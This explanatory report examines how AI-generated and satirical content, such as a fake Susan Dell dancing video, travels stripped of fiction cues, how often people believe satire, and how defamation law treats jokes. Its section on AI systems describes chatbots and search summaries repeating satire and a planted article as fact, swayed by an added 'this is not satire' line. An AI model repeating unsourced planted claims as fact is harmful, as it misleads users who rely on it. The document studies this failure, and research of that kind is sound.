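# Who decides what is obviously fictional when synthetic content circulates beyond its original audience

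## What makes a work obviously fictional, and to whom?

Synthetic content is images, audio, video and text that people generate or substantially alter with artificial intelligence (AI). Much of it is openly fictional, including jokes, fantasies, political satire and invented scenes with real people in them. People who see such a work where its maker published it usually know it is fiction. Others see a copy later, often without the caption or notice that marked it as invented, and some believe it shows something that really happened. Courts, lawmakers, platforms and fact-checkers make allowances for works that are "obviously" fictional, so each needs a way to decide what is obvious, and to whom.

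A video of Susan Dell dancing was first posted as fiction and was being presented as real twelve days later. Dell is a philanthropist and the wife of Michael Dell, who runs Dell Technologies. On 16 October 2026 the Instagram account danielag.ai posted a clip of her in a red dress, dancing at a gathering on a patio. Instagram lists the account as an AI-generated profile, which means the person it features does not exist. The post carried a notice of AI content, and its Spanish caption joked about aliens getting ready for Halloween and named the software used, CapCut with the video model Seedance 2.5. A week later a second Instagram account, dimensionais_, reposted the clip with a long Portuguese caption that presented it as a fictional picture of how Dell would be if a conspiracy theory about her reptilian descent were true. On 28 October the account allchronology posted it on X with the words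 "OMG, this isn't AI. something broke her!!!" This history comes from *FAKE Video of Susan Dell Dancing Was AI-Generated* (2026), which the fact-checking website Lead Stories published the next day.

The pictures hardly changed between the first post and the last, but their context and viewers did. A follower of danielag.ai had come for AI fantasies. A follower of allchronology may never have heard of the reptile theory, and may well have seen real footage of Dell in the Oval Office on 7 October that people online had dubbed "not real", according to LADbible's *Who is the woman standing with Trump in 'weird' White House clip* (2026). Whether a work is obviously fictional therefore depends on the work, its context and the viewer.

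### Cues, audiences and copies

Viewers can recognize fiction from internal or external cues. Internal cues are part of the work itself, such as an impossible event, a cartoon style, or words burned into the picture. External cues surround the work, such as the account name, the caption, the platform's label, or the site on which it appears. Nearly all the cues that marked the Dell video as invented were external.

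The original audience is the people to whom the maker published the work, who see it with its external cues. The downstream audience is everyone who meets it later, through reposts, downloads, screenshots or reports. A stripped copy is one that circulates without the external cues that marked the work as fiction. The followers of allchronology got a stripped copy, though two account names remained visible in the picture. The legible one, dimensionais_, means nothing to an English speaker. The other, danielag.ai, has an ending that suggests AI, but it had blurred.

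Satire criticises people or society through humour or exaggeration, and parody does so by imitating a particular person or work. Namibia Fact Check's *Satire and parody* takes similar definitions from the online Oxford dictionary. The Dell clip fits neither definition well. It is a Halloween fantasy with a conspiracy theory behind it, and it is hard to say whom it criticises. Much synthetic fiction also fits neither well, which matters where a rule protects satire and parody by name but does not mention other kinds of fiction.

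### What happens to the cues when a work travels

A platform's own repost button preserves the most context, since it normally shows the original post to a new audience with the account name, caption and label still attached. But the resharer can add a comment that contradicts the caption or label. On early Twitter, users often retyped or pasted each other's messages, and Marwick and boyd (2010) noted in *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately* that reposts were often altered and could lose any reference to the original.

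Downloading a file and uploading it again removes far more context. The notice, caption and profile type belong to the original post, so only what is in the picture carries over, and the new post supplies its own notice, caption and profile type. In April 2026 Lead Stories (2026) examined a clip that had moved from TikTok to X, in which Kai Trump, the president's granddaughter, seemed to reject her father's fiancée. The words "AI-generated" were still in the bottom-left corner, but the account that posted the clip on X presented it as family news, writing that Kai Trump "says" these things.

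If anyone had cropped that clip, the corner label would have been the first thing lost, because makers put notices at the edge to avoid spoiling the picture. An impossible event in the middle of the frame survives cropping fairly well.

A screenshot can remove evidence that a video is fictional, because it loses sound and movement. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Video Of Elon Musk And Family Walking Together Was AI-Generated*, describes a clip in which two women walking behind Musk vanish within seconds; a screenshot of the opening would look like an ordinary family outing. But a screenshot can also turn an external cue, such as an account name or caption, into an internal one by making it part of the picture, though a picture of a caption is as easy to forge as any other picture. When President Trump posted three AI-generated images on Truth Social in November 2026, with a story about the son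 of Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, the handle of an X account was still visible at the top. Lead Stories used the handle to trace the images back through X to Instagram, at least two copies earlier (*Real AND AI-Generated Details In Trump Post About Markwayne Mullin's Son Jim*, 2026). It also detected an invisible watermark in all three images, which helps only people who run a check.

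Translation can help by preserving a caption's disclosure, but it can also lose the caption's tone. Instagram's automatic translations of the Spanish and Portuguese captions on the Dell video kept the disclosures intact. *FAKE Video Does NOT Show Real Komodo Dragon Attack* (Malashenko, 2026) reproduces the Hindi caption of a video on X in which a giant reptile attacks a person. The caption jokes darkly about the attack by asking, roughly, what there was in the T-shirt worth eating. Users in English-speaking countries immediately saw a machine translation that opened "What was it like", which made the joke read as a sincere question about the experience.

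A news report that retells a spoof can leave out every sign that the original was fiction. In 2007 a commentator on the television programme *Fox and Friends* repeated a spoof article's story that a school district in Maine had set up a "ham task force" to protect Muslim pupils from their schoolmates' sandwiches. He assured viewers that he was "not making this up!" Viewers never saw the article, its style or the site it came from, so they had only his account to judge by. Aikin (2012) cites the episode in *Poe's Law, group polarization, and argumentative failure in religious and political discourse* as a case of political parody mistaken for fact.

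### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about such works tend to shift between three questions: whether AI made the work, whether what it shows is true, and whether the person who posted it presented it as fact. The answers vary independently, and the third can differ between posts of the same work. The Dell clip was presented as fact on X but not on Instagram.

An AI-made work can be false but harmless because nobody presents it as true. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026), a study of how Reddit users talk about low-grade AI content, describes a 60-second soap opera in which a humanoid ginger cat loses his love to a wealthy white rival with a luxury car. It has 186.5 million views, and viewers can hardly mistake it for news. The AI images that circulated after the US midterm elections in November 2026 are more troublesome. The British fact-checkers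 Full Fact found plenty of clues to their origin in *Fake images of Donald Trump being carried after US midterm elections* (2026), but people still shared them.

AI can also illustrate a story that is partly true. The images in the Mullin post suggest that the family visited Trump in the Oval Office during the son's recovery from a brain injury. The text beside them describes Mullin in tears "today". He did become emotional in public, but at his confirmation hearing on 18 March, eight months before Trump's post. Other details, such as Trump sending his private plane, do not match Mullin's own account. Nearly the same text had appeared on Facebook on 1 May, when "today" was already wrong by six weeks. The pictures in that version were not AI-generated, so the false caption misled readers about the date with genuine pictures just as it did with synthetic ones.

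Real footage can mislead without any use of AI. In February 2026 an X account posted a grainy clip of a woman behaving strangely at the White House. Payne (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show The "Strange Behavior Of A Woman"*, identified her as Susan Dell at a news conference the previous December; somebody had slowed the video down, which made her movements look unnatural. Snopes' *Alleged NYC Celebration of UnitedHealthcare CEO's Death and Marge Simpson* covers a video of people dancing that was said to show New Yorkers celebrating the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson. The caption is heavily sarcastic about "the universal American love of CEOS", but its claim about where and why people were dancing is not part of the joke, and Snopes rated that claim a miscaption.

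Finally, viewers sometimes refuse to believe real footage, as with the Oval Office clip of Dell. Over one year, the same woman was the subject of real footage that someone distorted, real footage that people called fake, and a fake that someone called real.

Most of the available tools test only whether content was made with AI. Lead Stories ran ten seconds of the dancing video through two detectors and got 87.5% from one. The other gave 4% at the start of the clip and soon rose to 99%, so a shorter excerpt might have passed as genuine. The signs that ordinary users look for have the same limit. The Reddit users whom Li and Banks studied pointed to merged anatomies, distorted faces and a sign that read "expror" instead of "exit". Such flaws are evidence of how someone made a picture, but not that the maker was joking, and a deceiver has good reason to remove them. An "AI-generated" label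 is similarly ambiguous. A viewer of the Kai Trump clip could believe the label and still conclude that the clip re-enacted something she had really said.

### Context collapse and Poe's law

Two ideas from the study of online communication, context collapse and the imagined audience, explain why makers so often misjudge what will be obvious. Marwick and boyd describe context collapse as the flattening of multiple audiences into one. Face to face, people adjust what they say to whoever is in the room. The anthropologist Michael Wesch had applied the phrase to the webcam in 2008, in a passage preserved by the archival research project InterPARES Trust. He wrote that almost everyone the speaker knows or has ever heard of is on the other side of the lens. People cannot write for everyone, so they write for an imagined audience. Marwick and boyd questioned Twitter users and received 226 replies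 from 181 of them. The sample was not representative, but many respondents pictured friends, fans or a reader much like themselves. Their actual readers could be quite different.

Their users worried mostly about their own reputations, such as a parent or an employer reading the wrong message. When synthetic fiction is misread, the harm falls instead on the person depicted and on the viewers who believe it. Context collapse also differs from label stripping. A post can reach strangers with every label in place and still puzzle them because they lack the background that made it funny. Aikin argues that parody in general depends on assumptions that speaker and audience share, and that when they share too few, the audience has no basis for working out what the speaker meant.

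Poe's law concerns what a viewer can find in the work itself. In a 2005 debate about creationism on a Christian web forum, Nathan Poe wrote that without "a winking smiley or other blatant display of humor" any parody of a creationist would fool someone. Aikin separates several claims made under this name. The weakest is that some readers will always mistake parodies of religious extremism for the real thing. A stronger one is that for every parody there is a sincere page just as extreme. The strongest, which follows from that, is that readers cannot recognize a parody from its content unless it has an overt sign of intent. Aikin does not argue that any of these claims is true, since he is interested in how invoking them affects a debate.

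His main example supports only the weakest version. Landover Baptist, a spoof church website, has for years published letters from readers who solemnly correct its theology. But the site links to a shop selling atheist T-shirts, so readers could have found out that it was a spoof, and Aikin suspects that the owners choose to publish letters from people who missed this.

AI video gives the stronger versions more material, because it can make a caricature look like real footage. Tereszcuk (2026), in *Video Of 'Woman Who Identifies As A Dog' Being Attacked By Dog*, examined an AI clip that an X account had posted as footage from "Clown World", adding "Yep, this is where we're at." The absurdity makes the clip convincing to viewers who already think the other side behaves this way. Even an impossible event doesn't always make a video obviously fictional. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Of Trump With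 Blond Giants Does NOT Show Real Event* (2026) concerns a video of the president in a cave with very tall strangers, and the website had already debunked similar images.

Even a cartoon style, seemingly the safest internal cue that a work is fictional, can fail because it doesn't show who made the image. An Instagram creator who regularly mocked Susan Dell made an AI image of her among the characters of the animated series *South Park*. In October 2026, an X account passed it off as an announcement of a coming episode, with invented messages from the show and from Dell. Lead Stories' *'South Park' Did NOT Tease A Susan Dell Episode* (2026) established that neither had posted anything of the kind. The style couldn't help viewers judge who had drawn the image, since the real show might well have done so. It had recently renamed itself "South America" to mock Apple and Google for renaming the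 Gulf of Mexico.

### Who decides in practice

Several parties decide whether a work is obviously fictional, at different times and for different purposes, and none of them has that official role. The company whose model produces the work decides first, by choosing what the model will make and what marks the output will carry. The maker then chooses the cues that the work is fictional and where to publish it, as danielag.ai did with some care. But the maker's word cannot be final. Namibia Fact Check quotes a warning from First Draft, a network that advises on verifying online content, that people use satire "strategically to bypass fact checkers", knowing they can answer any objection by saying they were never serious.

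Platforms decide which labels to attach to a post, how to translate its caption and whom to show it to. Users decide each time they share a post or scroll past it, and the account allchronology decided for its followers when it wrote "this isn't AI". Fact-checkers usually start from a copy that has already spread. Lead Stories published its check thirteen days after the original post and one day after the one on X. Courts decide only when somebody brings a case, and in defamation they ask how a hypothetical reasonable reader would have understood the publication. Legislators and regulators decide in advance by writing exceptions for satire or evident fiction into their rules, but they leave others to work out which works qualify.

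## How often do people take satire and synthetic fiction for fact?

Calling a work obviously fictional involves guessing how many viewers will recognize it as fiction. Researchers have measured something close to this for satirical news. In an American survey about claims that had spread widely on social media, an average of 7% of respondents called a claim that came from satire "definitely true", and the most widely believed one convinced about 16%. Much of the evidence on synthetic fiction comes from fact-checkers tracing single works from copy to copy, which explains how people come to be misled but doesn't give a percentage.

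### Belief in satirical news

In July 2019 the fact-checking website Snopes examined a story from The Babylon Bee, a conservative satirical news site. The columnist David French objected that the story was "obvious satire. Obvious." Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Shannon Poulsen, communication researchers at Ohio State University, were then running a related survey, which they described in Ohio State News' *Too many people think satirical news is real*. Every two weeks for six months, they picked ten of the most shared false political stories and asked more than 800 Americans whether claims drawn from them were true.

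Twenty-three of the claims came from The Babylon Bee, a satirical site. For eight of them, at least 15% of Republicans were confident that the claim was true. One of the most widely believed used invented quotations from Ilhan Omar, a Democratic member of Congress. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to believe the nine claims from The Onion, another satirical site. Almost one in eight Democrats was certain that Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to President Trump, had questioned the value of the rule of law.

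*Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news* (Poulsen, Bond and Garrett, 2023) later gave the full analysis, covering 480 Democrats and Republicans and 120 false claims, 48 of them from satire. The researchers rewrote each headline as a sober statement and left out the source and picture, so respondents did not see the satire itself. In one spoof headline, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez claims not to speak English when confronted with the details of her climate plan. Respondents read a plain statement that she had done this to avoid questions.

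The share of respondents who called a satirical claim "definitely true" ranged from under 3% to about 16%. For false claims from other sources, the average was 9% and the maximum about 20%. Some of these answers were probably insincere, because people sometimes endorse a claim that suits their party without believing it. In a similar survey after the 2020 election, the researchers asked about statements they had made up, and an average of 4% of respondents called them "definitely true". By that measure, few people sincerely believed the average satirical claim, though many believed a handful of them.

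The 7% also leaves out everyone who thought a claim was probably true. On a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 4 (definitely true), satirical claims averaged 2.35 and other falsehoods 2.41. Both are just under the midpoint of 2.5, so respondents on average leaned only slightly towards disbelief.

The gap in belief between the parties was large for some claims and small for others. A fifth of Republicans, but only 7% of Democrats, were sure that Omar had called being Jewish an inherently hostile act. For a claim from an Onion story about Alabama's abortion law, 9% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans were sure. Republicans believed more of the falsehoods overall, but the gap was narrower for satire. People of both parties were more sceptical of satirical claims that helped their own side than of other falsehoods that did so.

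The survey cannot show how many respondents would have recognized the original satire, because they judged a retelling with the joke taken out. They were in much the same position as the *Fox and Friends* viewers who heard about the "ham task force" from a man who believed in it. A respondent could also call the Omar claim true without having seen it before, because it fitted what they already thought of her.

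Poulsen and her colleagues were most troubled to find that the more Facebook likes, comments and shares a false story had attracted, the more people believed its claims. This link was stronger for satire, and at around 50,000 interactions the extra scepticism people showed towards satirical claims had disappeared. The data cannot show whether popularity spread the belief or people shared what they already found believable.

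People could come to believe popular satire because they see it repeatedly. In *Medium of mass misinformation*, Lin (2022) had participants read a set of headlines and, two days later, rate the truth of old and new ones. They rated the familiar headlines as truer, and the increase was about as large for ridiculous satirical headlines as for real ones. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. People read a familiar sentence more easily and mistake the ease for a sign of truth. The effect did not shrink in a second experiment, in which Lin warned participants that some of the headlines were satirical. A higher rating doesn't necessarily mean belief, since a headline can go from seeming absurd to seeming merely unlikely.

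A copy can also appear to come from a source that didn't produce it. In *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showed 2,580 British WhatsApp users true or false news messages, attributed either to BBC News or to nobody. Participants found the messages more credible when they carried the BBC's name. The experiment did not concern satire, but many satirical sites imitate the tone and layout of news sites, so a screenshot of one may gain some of the same credibility.

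### Missing the AI and missing the joke

Failing to notice that an image is AI-made is a different mistake from failing to notice that it is satire, and research on AI images mostly addresses the first. Guo and colleagues (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, attached AI-made pictures to news headlines. People were more likely to believe false headlines when they found the picture realistic and strong evidence for the story. Participants who first had to rate the picture's realism, surprisingness and value as evidence believed the false headlines slightly less.

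Looking closely at a picture therefore helps a little. But participants judged whether headlines were true, so we can't tell whether those who believed them would also have missed a joke. The satire survey showed its respondents no pictures, so it didn't test whether they could recognize synthetic images. To measure both mistakes, researchers would have to show the same people synthetic satire and ask them separately whether AI made it and whether its maker was joking.

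A September 2026 spoof of Vice President JD Vance shows how the two answers can differ. On 15 September the All-In Podcast published a recording in which the real Vance, looking ahead to the midterm elections, asked voters to "give us another chance". Five days later, at 3:15 p.m., the TikTok account goodguy.ai posted a video, labelled as AI-generated, in which a synthetic Vance introduces himself as "your buddy", complains that "gas is expensive" and calls the war in Iran stupid. At 8:05 p.m. the account keithedwards posted the video on X, commenting only that it had two million likes on TikTok, without claiming it was real or mentioning AI.

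Lead Stories' *FAKE Video of JD Vance Asking For 'Another Chance'* (2026), which traces these copies, points out a picture of a couch inside a heart on the wall behind the synthetic Vance. The picture may refer to an old false rumour about his memoir. A viewer who knew the rumour could get the joke without noticing that the video was AI-generated. A viewer who did notice, but had heard about the podcast, could take the video for a re-enactment, as a viewer of the Kai Trump clip could. That viewer would be right about the plea for another chance but wrong about the mention of a stupid war.

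### Labelled works that travelled as real

A gentler case is a video of nearly two minutes about a woman and a reindeer, which the Instagram account anton.yehorov posted on 5 October 2026 with the label "AI Content". In the story, a reindeer pins the woman against a guardrail, and she finds its injured white calf and takes it home. The mother tracks them to the farm, and they become a family. On 6 October the account prof.dr.osmanmuftuoglu reposted the video with a Turkish caption that began with remarks on love, compassion and parenthood.

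The second post kept some of the first post's identifying information. The first account's name remained in the corner of the picture and at the end of the caption. The post also kept information from Meta, Instagram's owner, suggesting that the video contained AI content, but viewers had to open the three-dot menu and choose "About this reel" to see it. Google's detector for SynthID, its invisible watermark, found nothing in a 30-second excerpt, which proves little because many AI tools do not add that watermark. According to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Woman Rescuing White Baby Reindeer* (2026), the remaining evidence was in the picture itself, where the antlers pass through the woman's body, the guardrail vanishes, and a large bottle of milk appears from nowhere.

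It is harder to say whether the repost presented the story as fact. The caption opens with a moral, but people draw morals from fables as readily as from news. The caption did, however, remove any prompt to wonder whether the story was a fable or news.

The ship-and-wave video shows a large vessel in a violent storm, with no joke and nothing impossible in it. On 5 October 2026 the account BroWire_ posted it on X, wondering how people had ever crossed "this ocean with medieval technology". Sarah Thompson's *FAKE Video Shows A Ship Swamped By A Massive Wave* (Lead Stories, 2026) traces the clip to 14 March, when the Instagram account innovate.oi posted it with an AI label and a caption describing it as AI-generated. The caption also mentions 8.9 million views within a day, so the clip was probably already circulating. Nobody knows who made it, or whether the maker labelled it.

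The label on the March copy may therefore have been added later by someone who recognized the clip as synthetic, and between March and October another person posted it without one. Viewers can't tell from the content of such a video that it is fictional, as readers of satire sometimes can. Detection tools did better, with one estimating an 81.1% chance that the video was AI-made and another a 99% chance for its thumbnail image.

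Public officials also mistake invented material for fact. In 2012, as Lin recounts, a politician attacked Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, over an eight-billion-dollar "Abortionplex" that existed only in a satirical article several months old. President Trump's post about the Mullin family in November 2026 is a more recent but imperfect parallel, because an official can share an AI-made picture as an illustration without believing it is a photograph.

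Fact-checkers' cases cannot show what proportion of synthetic fiction is mistaken for fact, because fact-checkers start from copies that are already spreading and seldom see a labelled video that misled nobody. The cases also do not usually establish what viewers believed, since views and likes come from both people who were fooled and people who were amused. Any count of cases is also likely to be too low. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) treats its collection of incidents of harm from generative AI as a lower bound because victims handle many incidents privately and public documentation is uneven.

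The percentages from experiments describe people whom a researcher has asked to judge, unlike people scrolling through a feed. In a study of AI pictures by Guo and colleagues, participants who had to examine a picture became a little harder to fool, so ordinary viewers may do worse than laboratory figures suggest. Surveys can also overstate how often people are fooled, by collecting opinions on a claim from people who would otherwise have ignored it.

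### AI systems as readers of satire

Some people now encounter satire through an AI system that has processed it for them. By June 2025, "Hey @Grok, is this true?" had become a common query to the chatbot on X, according to *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (Chopra, Dubey and Pestre, 2025), a report for the news agency AFP. Soon after their full release in 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) attributes both answers to facetious Reddit posts and articles from The Onion that the system apparently treated as fact.

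On 1 April 2020, Ben Black, who runs the community news site Cwmbran Life, wrote that the Welsh town of Cwmbran held the world record for roundabouts per square kilometre. He invented the figure and a quotation from a resident, and that afternoon he marked the story as an April Fools' prank. The next day he found that a larger national news website had copied it, and the copy stayed online despite his efforts to have it removed.

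In 2025 Black discovered that an AI Overview was presenting the record as real. In the screenshot in the BBC's *'Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news'*, a LearnDrive article that repeats the story appears directly under the summary. The system may therefore have relied on a copy without his correction, although TechSpot says the summary was based on Black's own article.

Someone who writes a hoax can hardly plan for AI systems reading it years later. In 2017 a writer known as Neuroskeptic published a spoof scientific paper on an invented disease, "Kyloren Syndrome", and years later an AI Overview described it as a real medical condition. The Decoder found that an ordinary Google search immediately showed the paper was satire. Neuroskeptic said that knowing the hoax might contaminate AI databases would have been a reason to think twice.

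The technology journalist Thomas Germain published an article, aimed at AI systems from the start, that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating tech journalists. Within a day, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews, as well as ChatGPT, were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not. The chatbots sometimes noted that the article might be a joke. When Germain added the words "this is not satire", they seemed for a while to treat it more seriously, according to his account in eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool* (2026). Like the words "this isn't AI" above the copy of the Susan Dell video on X, the added line offered assurance without evidence.

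Anecdotes like these reach the press because they are funny, and they are weak evidence of how often such systems fail. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) reported on a systematic test with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results debunked most false narratives, but left them unchallenged more often than search engines did. The test covered propaganda, which its makers want people to believe, so a system that handles it well might still mistake a joke for fact. In Full Fact's own test of chatbots, one Gemini model made a different error. It correctly answered that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London, but then claimed that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs, citing fake news articles as evidence.

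In a 2023 experiment described in *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (2025), an early version of ChatGPT identified 28 of 50 Onion headlines as sarcastic and wrongly called 7 of 50 serious headlines sarcastic. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models for satire they might have absorbed in training, using straightforward questions based on material from satirical sites such as The Onion and the French Le Gorafi. One question asked which country would send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. The paper quotes a misleading answer that names Italy, describes a secret agreement between the two governments, and credits *Le Monde*. A model can thus repeat a satirical claim and attribute it to a respectable source. Instructions to answer briefly made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation,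 by up to 20%, perhaps because a short answer leaves no room to explain that the premise is false.

Ahdritz and Kleiman tested whether models would discount a text whose source was visible and plainly unreliable. They invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, and had a model write about them in various styles, including fan fiction. Then they gave each tested model one of these texts, with its supposed web address, and asked for a fact that appeared in it. They told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources and to admit ignorance, but every model repeated the invented fact more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always. The same models could rank the sources correctly when asked.

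The models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. Satire often has no such document. For example, nobody had a reason to publish an article denying that Cwmbran held a record for roundabouts. The test used models from 2025 and earlier, so its percentages are out of date.

Two studies from October 2026 used newer systems. Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026), in *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, told models that articles from The Onion and the Australian site The Betoota Advocate were satirical, and asked what real event or habit each one mocked. Four small open models averaged between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5, and they often described invented characters as real people. When one article joked about a girlfriend who looks up from her phone and announces she will read 20 books this year, a model added that she had 38,000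 Instagram followers and a career in recruitment.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 4.5 on the Australian articles and explained the jokes almost perfectly. Another AI model did the scoring without verified answers to compare against, so small differences mean little, but the gap between small and large models is wide. Every model was told in advance that the articles were satire, so the scores don't measure whether the models could recognize it.

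Without that help, larger models did poorly too. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026) tested models on single sentences from satirical and factual Romanian news, with the names of people, places and organizations replaced by generic tags and words from other languages mixed in. On 391 sentences that human annotators approved, OpenAI's GPT-6 models scored between 55 and 59 out of 100 on a measure where guessing scores about 50. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B scored 62, and 73 after training on similar sentences, so the remaining words did hold some clues.

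Several weaker models also made the opposite error, calling most factual sentences satirical. One did so for 98% of them when the researchers swapped words at random. A model that labels everything satirical is no better at telling satire from fact than one that labels everything factual. The isolated sentences were also harder to judge than most stripped copies, which usually keep the names and the rest of the story. Some sentences from a satirical article are ordinary on their own, and neither a person nor a model could recognize them as satire.

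## How does defamation law decide whether readers would take a joke as fact?

Someone whose reputation suffers from a satire can sue for defamation, the publication of a false and damaging statement about a person. Lawyers call it libel when the statement is in a lasting form such as print or video. The claim fails if the work does not state facts about the person, so a case over a joke usually depends on whether readers would take it seriously. Courts ask how a reasonable reader, a hypothetical ordinary person, would have understood the publication, rather than counting the readers who believed it. Surveys of how many people believe satirical claims would therefore be of little use to a judge.

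American judges ask whether a reasonable reader could take the work as stating actual facts. English judges decide on the single meaning a reasonable reader would have taken from the work, then whether that meaning is factual and damaging enough to sue over. The two approaches often give the same answer for an original post but differ on copies, mainly because American law shields most people who share somebody else's work online.

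### The American cases

The American test for satire grew out of a 1979 *Penthouse* story about a baton-twirling Miss Wyoming whose sexual skills make men levitate. Kimerli Pring, the real Miss Wyoming that year, proved that readers thought the story was about her. She still lost on appeal, because nobody could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about her or events she took part in. In *You Can’t Be Serious*, an article on American defamation law, Erickson and Bunker quote Judge Oliver Seth explaining that it did not matter whether the magazine called the piece fiction or humour.

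The test reached the Supreme Court in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). *Hustler* had parodied Campari advertisements in which celebrities talked about their "first time", meaning their first taste of the liqueur. In the parody, the evangelist Jerry Falwell recalls a drunken encounter with his mother in an outhouse. A line at the foot of the page read "ad parody-not to be taken seriously", and the table of contents listed the piece as fiction. The jury rejected the libel claim because it found that no one could reasonably take the parody as fact, but it awarded Falwell damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court overturned the award, holding that a public figure can win such damages over a publication only if it contains a false statement of fact made with "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

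Falwell's case did not depend on anyone having believed the advertisement. *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990) concerned a newspaper column, not a joke. The columnist had accused a wrestling coach, Michael Milkovich, of lying at a hearing, and the newspaper defended the column as opinion. The Supreme Court held that opinion has no blanket protection and that a reasonable factfinder could conclude that the column implied perjury. By the same reasoning, the word "satire" in a caption would do little to protect a realistic video that accuses a real person of a specific and believable crime.

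The satire in *New Times, Inc. v. Isaacks* (Texas, 2004) was only slightly more absurd than the events it mocked. In 1999 a 13-year-old Texan wrote a Halloween story for school about shooting a teacher and two classmates. He got full marks, but Judge Darlene Whitten then ordered him into juvenile detention, where he spent five days. The *Dallas Observer*, an alternative weekly, responded with "Stop the madness", a mock news report about a six-year-old jailed for her book report on Maurice Sendak's *Where the Wild Things Are*. The Texas Supreme Court's opinion reproduces much of the article, in which the authorities shackle the girl after reviewing a disciplinary record that includes spraying a boy with pineapple juice. In the article, the district attorney, Bruce Isaacks, has considered trying her as an adult, "but even in Texas there are some limits".

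Some readers believed the report, and a week later the newspaper mocked them in print as "cerebrally challenged". Whitten and Isaacks sued. Two lower courts thought a jury should hear the case, since the article gave no notice that it was satire. The state's highest court ruled for the newspaper. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Texas high court finds satire not libelous* (2004), the court found the story as a whole too improbable to be reasonably believed, even though some readers had believed it. The ruling also depended on reading the whole story, which someone who saw only the headline and the photograph of the child would not have done.

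Some readers may have believed the satire in *Farah v. Esquire* and acted on it. In May 2011 *Esquire*'s Politics Blog reported that the publisher Joseph Farah was withdrawing and pulping a new book by Jerome Corsi, which argued that Barack Obama was not eligible to be president. Obama had released his birth certificate three weeks earlier. Farah and Corsi alleged that news organizations called to confirm the story, buyers demanded refunds, and some bookshops pulled the book. About ninety minutes after the post appeared, *Esquire* added a note "for those who didn't figure it out yet" that it was satire. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissal of the case in *Farah, et al. v. Esquire Magazine, et al* (Rogers, 2013).

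Her court accepted that "not everyone 'gets it' immediately", as quoted in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal court upholds Esquire's birther article*. The legal website Verdict's *The Risks of Defamation on Blogs, Twitter, and Facebook* (2013) explains that the standard was the reasonable reader, not the average one, who might be unreasonable. The court also assumed that this reader knew a good deal. Erickson and Bunker describe a regular reader of the Politics Blog who would know its past spoofs, including one offering sex tips from Donald Rumsfeld, and would know that Farah and Corsi were very unlikely to recant. The test did not account for a bookseller who heard the news second-hand and would not have known about the blog's past spoofs.

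*Novak v. City of Parma* tested the limits of parody outside libel law because it arose from an arrest. In 2016 Anthony Novak made a Facebook page that copied the name and picture of the police department in Parma, Ohio, and posted absurd announcements on it, such as a job advertisement urging minorities not to apply. About a dozen people contacted the police. When the department posted a warning about the fake page, Novak copied the warning onto his page. He also deleted comments saying the page was fake. Officers arrested him for disrupting police work, a jury acquitted him, and he sued the city and the officers.

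In an early ruling in 2019, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit allowed much of the suit to go ahead. It wrote that the legal standard is a reasonable reader, not the "most gullible person on Facebook", and it gave the confused callers little weight. In 2022 it nevertheless ruled for the officers. Readers' mistakes had not made the page unlawful, but the officers had immunity unless they broke clearly established law. No earlier case clearly protected copying the official warning or deleting comments that could have shown readers the page was a joke, as Novak had done.

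### When the judge decides and when a jury does

In the United States, a judge first decides whether a reasonable reader could take the work as stating facts. Rogers treated this as a question of law and answered it before any witness had testified, using the complaint and published articles that the court could take notice of. If the judge thinks reasonable readers might differ, a jury decides what the work conveyed. Falwell's claim went to a jury, which applied the test from the *Penthouse* case.

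For a satirist, winning early matters almost as much as winning. Rogers cites an earlier warning that a long and expensive lawsuit defeats the purpose of constitutional protection even if the defendant wins. The *Dallas Observer* published its story in November 1999 but didn't get its final judgment from the Texas court until September 2004.

American law considers the author's state of mind later, through the requirement of fault. Read literally, the actual malice standard would be met by every satirist, because satirists always know that their stories are false. The Texas court therefore changed what the publisher must have known. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explains that a public official must prove that the publisher of a satire knew a reasonable person would believe it, or recklessly disregarded whether one would. Someone who adds captions and notices to a synthetic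 video is in a good position under this rule, even if someone else later removes them.

### One meaning in English law

English judges decide alone what a publication means, usually at an early hearing. In *Vine v Barton*, Steyn (2024) interpreted posts on X in which the former footballer Joseph Barton called the broadcaster Jeremy Vine a "bike nonce" ("nonce" is slang for a paedophile). Barton denied accusing Vine of paedophilia and argued that the posts were mere abuse. Following standard practice, Steyn read the posts and watched the embedded videos before looking at either side's arguments, to form her own first impression.

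She took her principles from the Court of Appeal's ruling in *Blake v Fox* (2023), another Twitter dispute. The judge must find the single meaning that the words would convey to the ordinary reasonable reader, who is neither "avid for scandal" nor naive. What the author intended is irrelevant, and so is evidence of what readers actually understood, so neither a defendant's claim to have been joking nor witnesses who took the joke as fact can settle the meaning. The author's purpose can still count if it shows in the work. Spearman (2022), in *James Wilson v James Mendelsohn & Ors*, records an older ruling that the perceived intention of the publisher may colour the meaning.

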